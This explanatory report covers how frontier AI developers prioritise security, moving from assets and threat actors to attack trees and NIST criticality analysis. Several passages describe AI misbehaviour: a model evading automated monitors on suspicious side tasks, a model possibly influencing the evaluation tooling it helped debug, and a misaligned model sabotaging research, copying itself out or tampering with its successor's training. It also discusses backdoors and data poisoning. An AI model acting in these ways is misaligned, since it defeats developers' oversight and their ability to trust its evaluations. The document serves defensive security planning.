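# Deciding what to protect first in frontier AI development

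## What a frontier AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Security prioritisation in frontier AI development means deciding which of a company's systems, files and secrets to defend first, and against whom. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. It holds many assets, meaning anything whose theft, alteration or loss would harm the company or the public, and it cannot guard them all to the same standard. Security analysts have two formal methods for making these choices: attack trees, which diagram the steps leading to an attacker's goal, and criticality analysis, which ranks systems by the harm their failure would do. Both are of little use without an inventory of assets and some idea of who might attack them.

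### The assets, stage by stage

Training data is an asset that a developer never fully controls, since much of it comes from outside. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic listed the sources in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's training and testing. They were public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Anthropic then removed duplicates and filtered the mix. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, an introduction for security staff and AI developers, points out that someone can tamper with training data at every step, by planting text on the open web, mislabelling examples, or getting into the storage system with leaked credentials. Google advises recording where each dataset came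 from and every change to it, so that staff can trace the damage later.

Developers use the data to train a model on a compute cluster, a large set of specialised chips working together in a data centre. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each input influences the output, until the model's predictions come close to the desired ones. The cluster is worth protecting because developers can't train models without it, and because code running on it can access both the data and the weights. Google recommends giving each training job access only to the data it needs.

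Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrated on weights because they are the product of expensive data, computing power and research. Estimates from that time put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND also thought weights were easier to defend than most other assets, because they fill terabytes, which makes copying them out easier to notice, and because few people need to read them whole.

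Training also depends on what the researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better network architecture, a low-compute refinement made after the main training run, and a trick that makes the finished model run faster. Some insights fit into a sentence, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. They are found in documents, chat messages and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has chips, data and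 engineers.

Testing comes next. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 taken at different points in training, including some "helpful-only" versions without the safety training. A thief might well prefer these to the model the company meant to release, because they had no safeguards. The tests run on evaluation infrastructure, which consists of the test environments, the tasks, the code that grades the answers, and the records of results. For Opus 4.6, the results went into a report, which an internal team criticised. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided which level of safeguards the model required, and altered results could have distorted their decision.

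Staff also use models inside the company, before and after release. The asset to protect here is oversight tooling, meaning the monitors, logs and review systems that let people see what models do. This tooling is already needed, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at finishing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) predicts that internal use will grow in importance because, as models take over AI research, more of a model's economic value will come from work inside the company than from serving customers.

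Releasing a model makes it more exposed. A model that serves the public has to stay online, which limits how far a developer can isolate it, and some customers run copies on their own premises. The model's outputs also become an asset to protect. Thiergart and colleagues list them as one because a rival can use them for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

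An asset can come to harm in more than one way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, carry over three standard terms from information security:

- **Confidentiality** means that an asset stays secret. Someone who copies a model's weights breaks it.
- **Integrity** means that an asset stays authentic and unaltered. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase switches on, breaks it.
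- **Availability** means that an asset works when people need it. Someone who floods a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaks it.

Assets differ in whether they most need secrecy, integrity or availability. Public web pages are hardly secret, but changes to them can pass into the model. Test questions need secrecy because, as Anthropic explains, answers that appear online can slip into the training data, and a model may then recite them and earn an inflated score. A monitoring log probably needs integrity and availability more than secrecy, since its readers will be misled if it is edited and learn nothing if it is missing.

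Banerjee and Aarne believe that the market gives developers enough reason to protect availability, because they lose revenue as soon as a service goes down. In their view, RAND's work already addresses confidentiality, while integrity gets too little attention from anyone. The published guidance mostly supports this view. RAND left integrity and availability out of its study of model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them only where they affect confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues name all three as objectives, but only for the highest level of security. Anyone who uses this literature to set priorities will find much more about theft than about tampering.

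### Alignment assurance

Tampering also matters because it affects how a developer comes to trust its own model. "Alignment" has many definitions, not all of them compatible. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that much research in practice uses a modest one, ensuring that AI behaves as intended, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. It defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected. Alignment assurance is therefore justified confidence, based on evidence, that a model will act as its developers intend. How much confidence is justified depends on how the evidence was produced. Similarly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that the confidence an audit's conclusions deserve depends partly on the auditor's scope, access and methods.

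Opus 4.6 is again an example. In a risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's autonomous actions contributing significantly to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The supporting evidence included automated audits covering thousands of transcripts, tests of the model's ability to sabotage, and observations from internal use. These showed a rate of misaligned behaviour comparable to that of the company's best-aligned recent models, and no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The results came from Anthropic's evaluation infrastructure, and the company disclosed that its staff, short of time, had relied extensively on Opus 4.6 itself to debug that infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems.

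The company acknowledged that a misaligned model in that position could influence the tools used to measure it. But it judged the danger insignificant in this case, partly because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with misaligned goals, and partly because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the evidence may have passed through infrastructure that the model had helped repair.

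The claim can fail at any link, even if no secret leaks. If someone replaced the tested model with another before release, the test results would still be accurate, but the claim would be false. If someone changed the grading code, the company would release the right model based on worthless results. The level of assurance also changes with the evidence. For Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at low rather than very low. The reason, which it had discussed in an August 2026 risk report, was that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

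### The attackers

Criminals want money, so they are likely to choose attacks that can make it, such as stealing weights or demanding a ransom. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main suspects for integrity attacks, since corrupting a model takes skill and earns little. They consider one exception, in which a gang biases a model that traders rely on and then trades ahead of its advice, but they think the scheme is too uncertain to be worth the effort.

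States have more reasons to attack and far more resources. They may want the technology for themselves, or want a rival's military systems to fail at the right moment, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely source of integrity attacks. Fear of discovery restrains them somewhat, because being caught could damage diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. Developers are recruiting staff to counter the threat, as Constantin describes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Rival companies don't fit neatly into either category. US agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

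Insiders already have access. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to tighten limits on what employees can reach. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing five people familiar with the company, that staff had raised concerns about its security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. An insider may also be working for a state, so the categories overlap. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly on the training data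 and the weights.

The last attacker is the model itself. A model whose goals differ from its developer's might sabotage research, copy itself outside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at such models.

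### Grading attackers and defences

An attack by a state can be anything from a routine break-in to a project that runs for years, so RAND grades operations by their resources. Its scale of operational capacity runs from OC1 to OC5, and each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed against it.

| Level | Resources of the operation (OC) | Typical examples | Protection at the matching level (SL) |
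|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no prior infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000; own infrastructure, no prior access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets | Likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
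| 3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major infrastructure, no prior access. Also insiders, with fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million; vast infrastructure and state support | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
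| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion; state infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by those states |

Insiders and criminal gangs share a row because robust defences against them cost about the same, although some of the measures differ. The level of assurance falls towards the bottom of the table, and at SL5 a developer could only plausibly claim to be safe.

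The best-known developers appear to be about halfway up the scale of security levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Security at that level is enough against criminals but not reliably enough against a government's hackers.

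### Why some assets have to come first

Each security level costs much more than the one before. RAND recommends that a company get the controls of one level working well before it spends heavily on the next, but start early on anything that takes years to build. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable. Security staff are also limited. Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company that has hardened its software can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

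Security measures can make researchers' work less convenient. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Protecting insights is even more inconvenient, because researchers share them in ordinary conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little friction at the two lowest security levels and noticeable constraints at the third. Above that, a company would need isolated rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Thiergart and colleagues hope for strong security that does not slow innovation, but they list as an open question whether training spread over several sites would be feasible under their own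 restrictions.

A developer can save resources by protecting some assets less than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Their framework helps such a company work out what each level would require. They leave the developer to decide which insights are most important and which measures within a level are most urgent.

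## How attack trees compare attacks and defences

Security analysts draw an attack tree to find the cheapest or likeliest way for an attacker to reach a particular goal, and to see how much a defence would change that cost or likelihood. The method descends from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a machine might fail. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) trace the method to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, and the name "attack trees" to a 1998 paper by Salter and co-authors. Most writers nevertheless credit Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who explained the method in a magazine for programmers.

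### Goals, alternatives and steps

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) starts with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the diagram and is called the root. Below it are four ways to succeed: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which requires the attacker to be listening and the owner to say the combination aloud. Eavesdropping is therefore an AND node, which fails if either part fails. The steps at the bottom, which the analyst does not divide further, are the leaves. The analyst has to supply values only for the leaves and can calculate everything above them from those.

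The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". Under the values Schneier chose for illustration, the only possible attacks on the safe were cutting it open and bribing the owner. Dollar costs are more informative. The analyst gives an OR node the cost of its cheapest child, because a sensible attacker would choose that one, and gives an AND node the total cost of its children. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to someone who knew the combination. He then supposed that the owner paid this person more, so that the bribe would rise to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rose only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker would hire thugs to make threats instead. The pay rise made bribery $60,000 more expensive but added only $40,000 to the attacker's cost, and a further rise would add nothing.

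Schneier also drew a larger tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users at the time argued over whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Breaking the encryption was only one of many branches on the tree, and a hard one. It was much easier to record what the victim typed or alter the program on the victim's disk, and a longer key would not prevent either.

The answer also depends on who is attacking. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, whereas bored graduate students will not usually bribe or blackmail anyone. The analyst removes the branches that a given attacker could not or would not use, then recalculates. Each of RAND's grades of attackers includes a budget, which is one of the figures needed for this.

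### What a tree means

Schneier explained his rules informally. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied exact definitions in 2005. For them an attack is a collection of basic steps, and the meaning of a tree is the set of all the attacks it allows, which they call an attack suite. Finding the suite is mechanical:

- A leaf allows one attack, consisting of that step alone.
- An OR node allows every attack that any of its children allows.
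- An AND node allows every combination that takes one attack from each child.

One example is an attack suite with three ways into a building. The intruder can steal a key, force the lock or pick the lock, and must then open the door. An analyst could draw this as three separate branches, or as an AND node that joins a choice of the three methods to "open door". Both trees represent the same attack suite, so they mean the same thing.

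A calculated value should be the same whichever equivalent tree the analyst draws. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that it is if the order and grouping of a node's children do not affect the result and the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For cost, the AND rule is addition and the OR rule takes the minimum. The second condition is then x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z), which is always true.

Some measures that seem sensible give different values for two drawings of the same attacks. Mauw and Oostdijk considered the cost of defending against all the attacks in a suite. To stop one attack, the defender blocks whichever step is cheapest to block, so an AND node takes the minimum. To stop all of them, the defender must block every alternative, so an OR node takes the sum. Suppose that guarding the door of the building costs 5 and blocking any other step costs 10. On the drawing with a single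 "open door" leaf, the total is the smaller of 5 for the door and 30 for the three other steps, which is 5. On the drawing with three branches, it is 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, because the sum includes the same guard three times. Defence costs therefore need a separate method.

The usual rules for attackers are these:

| Measure | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Minimum | Sum |
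| Lowest skill needed | Minimum | Maximum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Minimum | Maximum |
| Chance of success, attacker takes the best branch | Maximum | Product |

Multiplying the steps' probabilities of success is valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Two independent steps that each work half of the time will both work a quarter of the time. If both steps depend on whether the same guard is alert, they succeed or fail together, and the chance that both work is a half. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer note that analysts who calculate probabilities must either assume independence or give up the simple bottom-up procedure.

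The procedure also goes wrong when two branches share a step. An attacker may need to phish a victim only once to get both a username and a password, but if "phishing" sits under both, the AND node that joins them adds its cost twice. Some measures, such as the skill required, are unaffected because the AND node takes the maximum, which doesn't change when the same number is counted twice. Double counting does distort costs and probabilities, which are usually what an analyst wants to know.

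### The most damage for a given budget

Attackers can do harm without reaching their goal. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) give the example of thieves who wreck a cash machine with explosives but fail to get the money. The paper therefore assigns a cost to every leaf and a damage value to every node. The damage of an attack is the sum of the damage values of all the nodes it reaches. An analyst can then calculate how much damage an attacker could do with a given budget.

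Their worked example is a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, which costs 1 unit, or by destroying the production robot. Destroying the robot means forcing a door, which costs 2, and placing a bomb, which costs 3. The broken door is $10,000 of damage, the robot $100,000 and the halt in production $200,000. With three leaves there are eight possible attacks:

| Steps taken | Cost | Damage | On the Pareto front? |
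|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Door | 2 | $10,000 | No |
| Bomb | 3 | 0 | No |
| Cyberattack and door | 3 | $210,000 | Yes |
| Cyberattack and bomb | 4 | $200,000 | No |
| Door and bomb | 5 | $310,000 | Yes |
| All three | 6 | $310,000 | No |

An attack is on the Pareto front if no other attack does more damage at the same or lower cost, or the same damage at a lower cost. Forcing the door alone is not on the front, because the cyberattack costs less and does more damage. An attacker with 2 units to spend can do at most $200,000 of damage, and one with 5 units can do at most $310,000.

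The front is more useful to the factory's owner than the cost of the cheapest attack. Suppose the owner blocks the cyberattack completely. An attacker with 4 units, who could have done $210,000 of damage, can now only break the door, but an attacker with 5 units can still do $310,000. Whether the defence is worth buying depends on which attacker the owner expects.

Finding the front gets hard as trees grow, because each extra leaf doubles the number of possible attacks. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga proved that the problem is NP-complete, even for trees without shared steps, so no known method is fast in every case. It is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable load into a bag of limited size.

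An analyst can save work by moving up the tree and discarding inferior attacks at each node, but this can remove steps that a damaging attack needs. Placing a bomb, for example, costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so an analyst who discarded it at its own leaf would never find the $310,000 attack. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solved this by recording a third value for each attack, which shows whether it reaches the node. They keep attacks that do, because these may become valuable further up. For trees with shared steps, they instead use integer linear programming, a standard technique for choosing whole-number quantities under constraints.

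The bottom-up method was tested on a published tree of attacks on a sensor network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. The tree has 22 leaves, which allow about four million possible attacks. Checking every one took 34 hours, while the bottom-up method took less than a twentieth of a second. Three small attacks accounted for much of the damage: a leak by an insider, the theft of a base station and the theft of its code. When the analysis included each step's chance of success, the insider leak was part of every attack on the front except doing nothing, so it was the first thing to defend against.

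### Adding the defender

The trees so far contain only the attacker's moves. In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues let analysts add defensive measures at any level. A defence blocks the attack it is attached to, and the attacker may be able to disable the defence. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) give an example tree for stealing a user's data. Regular software updates stop two kinds of attack, but an attacker can stop the updates by hijacking the system that looks up internet addresses. The tree includes no countermeasure against blackmailing the user.

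Copae and colleagues assign costs to both the attacker's and the defender's actions, whereas earlier work assigned them only to the attacker's and so treated the defender's budget as unlimited. In their model, the defender buys a set of defences, and the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works. The Pareto front shows the most that each efficient defence budget can force the attacker to spend.

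One small example has two alternative attacks, which cost the attacker 5 and 10. Defending against the first costs 4, and defending against the second costs 8. With no defences, the attacker pays 5. Blocking only the cheaper attack raises this to 10. Blocking only the more expensive one wastes 8, since the attacker still pays 5. Blocking both costs 12 and leaves no attack that works. The Pareto front, written as (defender's cost, attacker's cost), is (0, 5), (4, 10) and (12, ∞).

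A larger example, which they adapted from earlier work, concerns stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. The costs have no units. Phishing appears under two nodes, so Copae and colleagues calculated the front twice, once as if the attacker had to pay for phishing each time and once correctly:

| | No defence | Next point on the front | Last point on the front |
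|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing counted twice | (0, 90) | (30, 150) | (50, 165) |
| Phishing counted once | (0, 80) | (20, 90) | (50, 140) |

The cheapest attack is to phish the victim and log in, which costs 80 units, but the first calculation wrongly gives the cheapest as an attack at the cash machine, at 90. In that calculation, the bank's customer can stop the cash machine attack by covering the keypad, which costs 30. The attacker then turns to online banking, at 150. Adding confirmation by text message costs another 20, and the attacker then returns to the cash machine with a camera that defeats the covered keypad, at a total of 165.

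The error would change what a defender buys. Someone with 30 units who trusted the first calculation would cover the keypad and expect the attacker to have to pay 150. But covering a keypad does nothing against phishing, so the attacker would still pay only 80. On the correct front, the best first purchase is the text messages, which cost 20 and raise the attacker's cost to 90.

Getting this right takes more computing. Copae and colleagues convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that checks each step only once, and they place defences before attacks. This took about a thousand seconds on random trees of 300 to 325 nodes, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the simple method on trees with no shared steps. That is still fast enough for a decision that a company makes a few times a year. Choosing a point on the front is a separate question for economic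 models of security spending.

### Attack graphs and trees for machine learning

Some work on machine learning uses attack graphs, a related kind of diagram. Each node typically stands for either a condition in a real network, such as the attacker being able to run programs on a certain server, or an exploit that leads from one condition to another. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) surveys 70 kinds of security graph and records which ones software can generate automatically from network data. An analyst usually builds an attack tree by working down from a goal.

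*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs from network scans and public lists of software flaws. Ordinary tools treated a file of training data like any other file, so they did not show that someone who edits it can change a model's decisions. The paper added rules that connect a model to its algorithm, its training data and the machines that store them. The logic is close to that of an attack tree, since a rule applies only when all of its preconditions are met, while a condition can be met through any one of the rules that lead to it.

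To score the attacks, eight experts compared attributes in pairs, judging, for instance, which of two kinds of access was harder for an attacker to get, and by how much. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as strong. The highest severity scores went to attacks that need only outside access to a model, such as finding inputs that fool it or copying it by asking it many questions. Poisoning, or corrupting the training data, scored low despite its impact because the attacker would need permission to write to that data.

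That made sense for the systems they considered, which they modelled on Uber's and Google's machine-learning platforms and which started with a company's own data store. It makes much less sense for a frontier developer that trains on public web pages, where anyone can plant text. The experts' agreement would not have revealed this problem, because they all scored the same description of a system.

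In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), researchers at Intel, argue that a defender should start from vulnerabilities rather than attacks. They say a defender who works down from each attack has to examine the product again every time and needs to see into every part of it. They propose listing the vulnerabilities once, recording what each would let an attacker do to the AI, and then looking up which attacks this makes possible. To keep the records comparable, they define eight types of asset, including datasets, model parameters and validation results, and nine attacker capabilities: four degrees of reading an asset, four degrees of changing it, and withholding it.

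The finer scale captures cases that "secret" and "unaltered" do not. For example, an attacker might control one of a dataset's two sources but be unable to see the other. The attacker can make limited changes to the first source, provided they pass inspection. The attacker has a weaker capability over the whole dataset, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call "contribute", meaning the ability to add material without being able to read the rest. This can do real harm in AI because it allows some forms of poisoning.

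In *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (2018), Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues doubted that anyone could build trees upwards from the vulnerabilities in a complex system, because vulnerabilities combine in too many ways. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues partly avoid this problem by sorting vulnerabilities into a few capabilities before combining them, and they have written software to automate the search. Their method shows which attacks are possible but not how much each would cost or how likely it is, so it cannot rank attacks as a tree with costs assigned can.

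Neither of these works is an attack tree with numbers for a frontier developer. RAND's scored list of ways to steal model weights is closer in subject, but it does not break a goal into alternative and joint steps. A developer that had drawn such a tree would have good reason to keep it private, since it would show the company's weaknesses and what each would cost to exploit. Copae and colleagues looked for published trees on which to test their software and found only a limited number with 50 to 100 nodes. They explain that owners typically keep larger ones confidential. The public literature is therefore a poor guide to how much developers use the method.

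### Missing branches, guessed values and attackers who adapt

Schneier conceded that an analyst might forget an attack. He suggested giving the tree to someone else to add whatever they could think of, and repeating this, perhaps for several months. Because an OR node takes the value of its cheapest child, adding a forgotten alternative can lower the calculated cost of reaching the goal but never raise it. If the other values are right and no attack includes needless steps, the cost at the root is therefore the most that a well-informed attacker would have to pay.

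Supporters of the method reply that trees can be reused. A finished tree for PGP can become a branch of the tree for any system that uses PGP, and whoever borrows it needs only the value at its root. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer add that specialists can work on different branches at the same time. Reuse helps most with things that many organisations share, such as email programs and door locks, and less with systems that only a handful of companies run.

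A more serious problem is that the leaf values are hard to estimate. Analysts break attacks into small steps partly because they believe small steps are easier to estimate, but Buldas and colleagues say this has proved wrong in practice. For example, most companies can find out how often criminals skim bank cards, but struggle to find out how often they do it with one particular audio technique. The data exist for nodes in the middle of the tree, where the bottom-up procedure cannot use them.

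Buldas and colleagues responded with a method that accepts whatever an analyst knows. The analyst can enter a value at any node, or a comparison such as "skimming is more common than physical attacks on card holders", and software looks for a set of values that fits both these statements and the structure of the tree. If the statements contradict one another, the software can identify the smallest group that conflicts or find the values that come closest to satisfying them all. The researchers tested the method on attacks against cash machines. They argue that any consistent set of values is better than none, because the analyst can then ask what would happen if something changed. That is reasonable for comparing defences, where a rough figure may be enough to show which branch an attacker would turn to next. But consistency is no reason to trust the figure at the root, and a company with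 few recorded incidents has little to enter.

Attackers also change their plans, and the models allow for this only in part. In the trees of Copae and colleagues, the attacker responds to the defences, but only once and with full knowledge of them. This is a cautious assumption for a defender, since an attacker who knew less would pay at least as much. The cost-damage model with probabilities underestimates the attacker, because it assumes that the attacker pays for every step in advance and tries them all at once. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give an example with two alternative steps that each cost 1 and work half of the time, so buying both costs 2 and succeeds three times in four. A patient attacker would try one and pay for the other only if the first failed, which gives the same chance of success for an average cost of 1.5. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga leave such attackers to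 future work.

*The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative* (Horne, Mauw and Tiu) separates the choices that an attacker controls from those that fall to the environment or to an active defender. An ordinary OR node represents a choice in which the attacker can take the easiest branch. If a defender who is watching can decide which branch remains open, an ordinary OR node makes the attack look easier than it is.

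The damage values also come from outside the tree, and they may be the roughest. The published tree of the panda network had none, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga estimated them from the economic value of giant pandas and the average size of a reserve.

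## How criticality analysis ranks systems by consequence

Criticality analysis is one way to get rough estimates of the damage values that an attack tree needs. For each component, analysts estimate how much of its purpose the organisation could no longer fulfil if the component failed or someone altered it. For a factory's production robot, they would start by estimating how much output would stop without it, whether the cause was a bomb, a fire or a worn bearing. At this stage they would ignore how an intruder could reach the robot and at what cost, which the attack tree shows.

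Criticality analysis comes from safety engineering. In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), engineers list the ways each part of a machine can fail, work out how each failure would affect the whole machine, and rank the failures, usually by severity and likelihood. Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues (2018) adapted this kind of analysis to information security for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (NIST IR 8179). Organisations had come to depend on complicated systems assembled from other companies' products, and the government agencies that already ranked their systems had no standard method. Paulsen, Feldman and Witte (2018) say in *Putting First Things First*, a short summary of the model, that the model drew on dozens of existing methods, including medical triage.

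Earlier guidance mostly ranked projects by the organisation's goals, or components by the needs of their own system. Neither ranking shows how much a component matters to the whole organisation. The NIST model connects the two approaches by working down from the goals to the components and then back up.

### Down from the goals

The model has five processes, labelled A to E. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate them with an invented organisation that is replacing the software that tracks its assets. This software is part of a larger enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also handles personnel, purchasing and finance.

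In **Process A**, the organisation defines the procedure by deciding what the analysis will cover, who will do each part, how they will share results, and which events, such as the discovery of a new vulnerability, will require an update. In the example, the project manager limited the analysis to the new software. Analysing the whole organisation would have been ideal, but the manager had neither the authority nor the time to do it.

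**Process B** analyses the programme, which is a set of goals and the activities that serve them. The programme manager writes down the goals, maps the activities into workflows, and ranks the workflows by how badly a disruption would affect the goals. The four workflows in the example cover expensive technology such as servers, other expensive assets such as property, raw materials, and changes to equipment such as a new location or owner. An analyst asked staff how long a process could be delayed before the organisation noticed, and how they knew the information they relied on was correct. The team then sorted the activities into "highly", "moderately" and "less" critical.

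**Process C** analyses the systems that the most important workflows depend on. A systems architect lists what each workflow needs and which systems provide it, counting people and procedures as systems too. In the example, the architect's team considered what would happen if someone applied a patch incorrectly or a key employee resigned. They treated each security control as a subsystem, since controls can also fail. They chose two subsystems for closer study: the inventory database, which a cloud company would host, and the in-house application staff would use to read and change it.

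**Process D** repeats the exercise for the components of those systems. The engineers in the example counted users' behaviour as a component of the application. When they examined the user interface, they found inputs that might exploit a vulnerability and corrupt the database or make it unavailable. Components bought from a supplier are harder to assess because the supplier may disclose little about them. Paulsen and colleagues suggest testing such a component, getting assurances in the contract, or treating it as critical.

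Processes B, C and D each end with baseline criticality levels, which are provisional ranks such as high, moderate and low. The people working at each layer assign these ranks before anyone compares the layers.

### Five operating states

To set a baseline level, analysts consider what would happen in different operating states. Paulsen and colleagues list five: a component may not work at all, work in an impaired way, work normally, work faster or produce more than usual, or do its job while also doing something unintended. Analysts also consider how long a state would last, because a harmless interruption can become serious if it continues.

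Another invented example, the planning of a "smart city", shows how much the answer can vary between states. The planners left out the normal state and split "impaired" into slow operation and unsafe or insecure operation. They gave these severity ratings:

| Operating state | Taking a child to day care | Satellite navigation | A vehicle's sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not happen or work | Moderate | Low | Moderate to high |
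| Slow | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Unsafe, insecure or compromised | High | Moderate to high | High |
| Faster or more than needed | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Works, but with an unwanted addition | Moderate to high | Low | High |

If satellite navigation stopped working, drivers would get lost and cause some congestion. If someone compromised it, they could track people's movements and perhaps alter the data. An analyst who considered only an outage would rank navigation near the bottom. A frontier developer could make the same mistake with a monitor by considering only what would happen if it stopped, and not if it kept running but omitted certain events.

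### Back up through the dependencies

In **Process E**, the people who did the earlier analyses work together from the bottom up, tracing how a problem in one component would affect its system, the workflow and the programme. They look for components that several systems share, groups of components from a single supplier, and gaps in the controls. They then add what they know about threats and vulnerabilities, and set the final criticality levels of the systems and components. The programme-level ranks normally don't change.

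In the business-software example, the review found that some planned controls were excessive, while no control covered a resource shortage at a point where the new software and the wider ERP system depended on each other. A failure in one part of the application could also have spread through the whole ERP system. Some components with low baseline criticality levels fed parts of the ERP system where an incorrect input would do significant harm, so the team raised the levels of those components and of the controls that might prevent such an error.

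A component's level generally cannot exceed that of the most critical system it supports, so its rank depends on having a complete list of those systems. In one case, the components had not changed, but the engineers who set their baseline levels had looked only at the software they were building. Similarly, in a smart city, the transport and medical groups depended on the same sensors because ambulances would have to communicate with traffic signals and automated vehicles.

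A final level can also preserve some of the reasoning behind it. Paulsen and colleagues suggest scores such as 1.3.2, where the project is rated 1, the system within it 3, and the component within that system 2. They advise organisations to choose a scoring method detailed enough that fairly few components rate high, to be cautious about lowering any level, and to decide how long the levels will remain valid.

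Final levels can reflect likelihood as well as consequence. During the review, analysts consider how likely each bad state is, given the existing controls, and may raise the level of a vital component that nothing protects. Multiplying a final level by the likelihood of an attack may therefore count the lack of protection twice, so baseline levels are a better source for the damage values in an attack tree.

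### Why the goal decides the ranking

Each system's rank depends on the goals the programme manager writes down in Process B. For example, a frontier developer might want to keep its model secret, or to know whether the model is safe.

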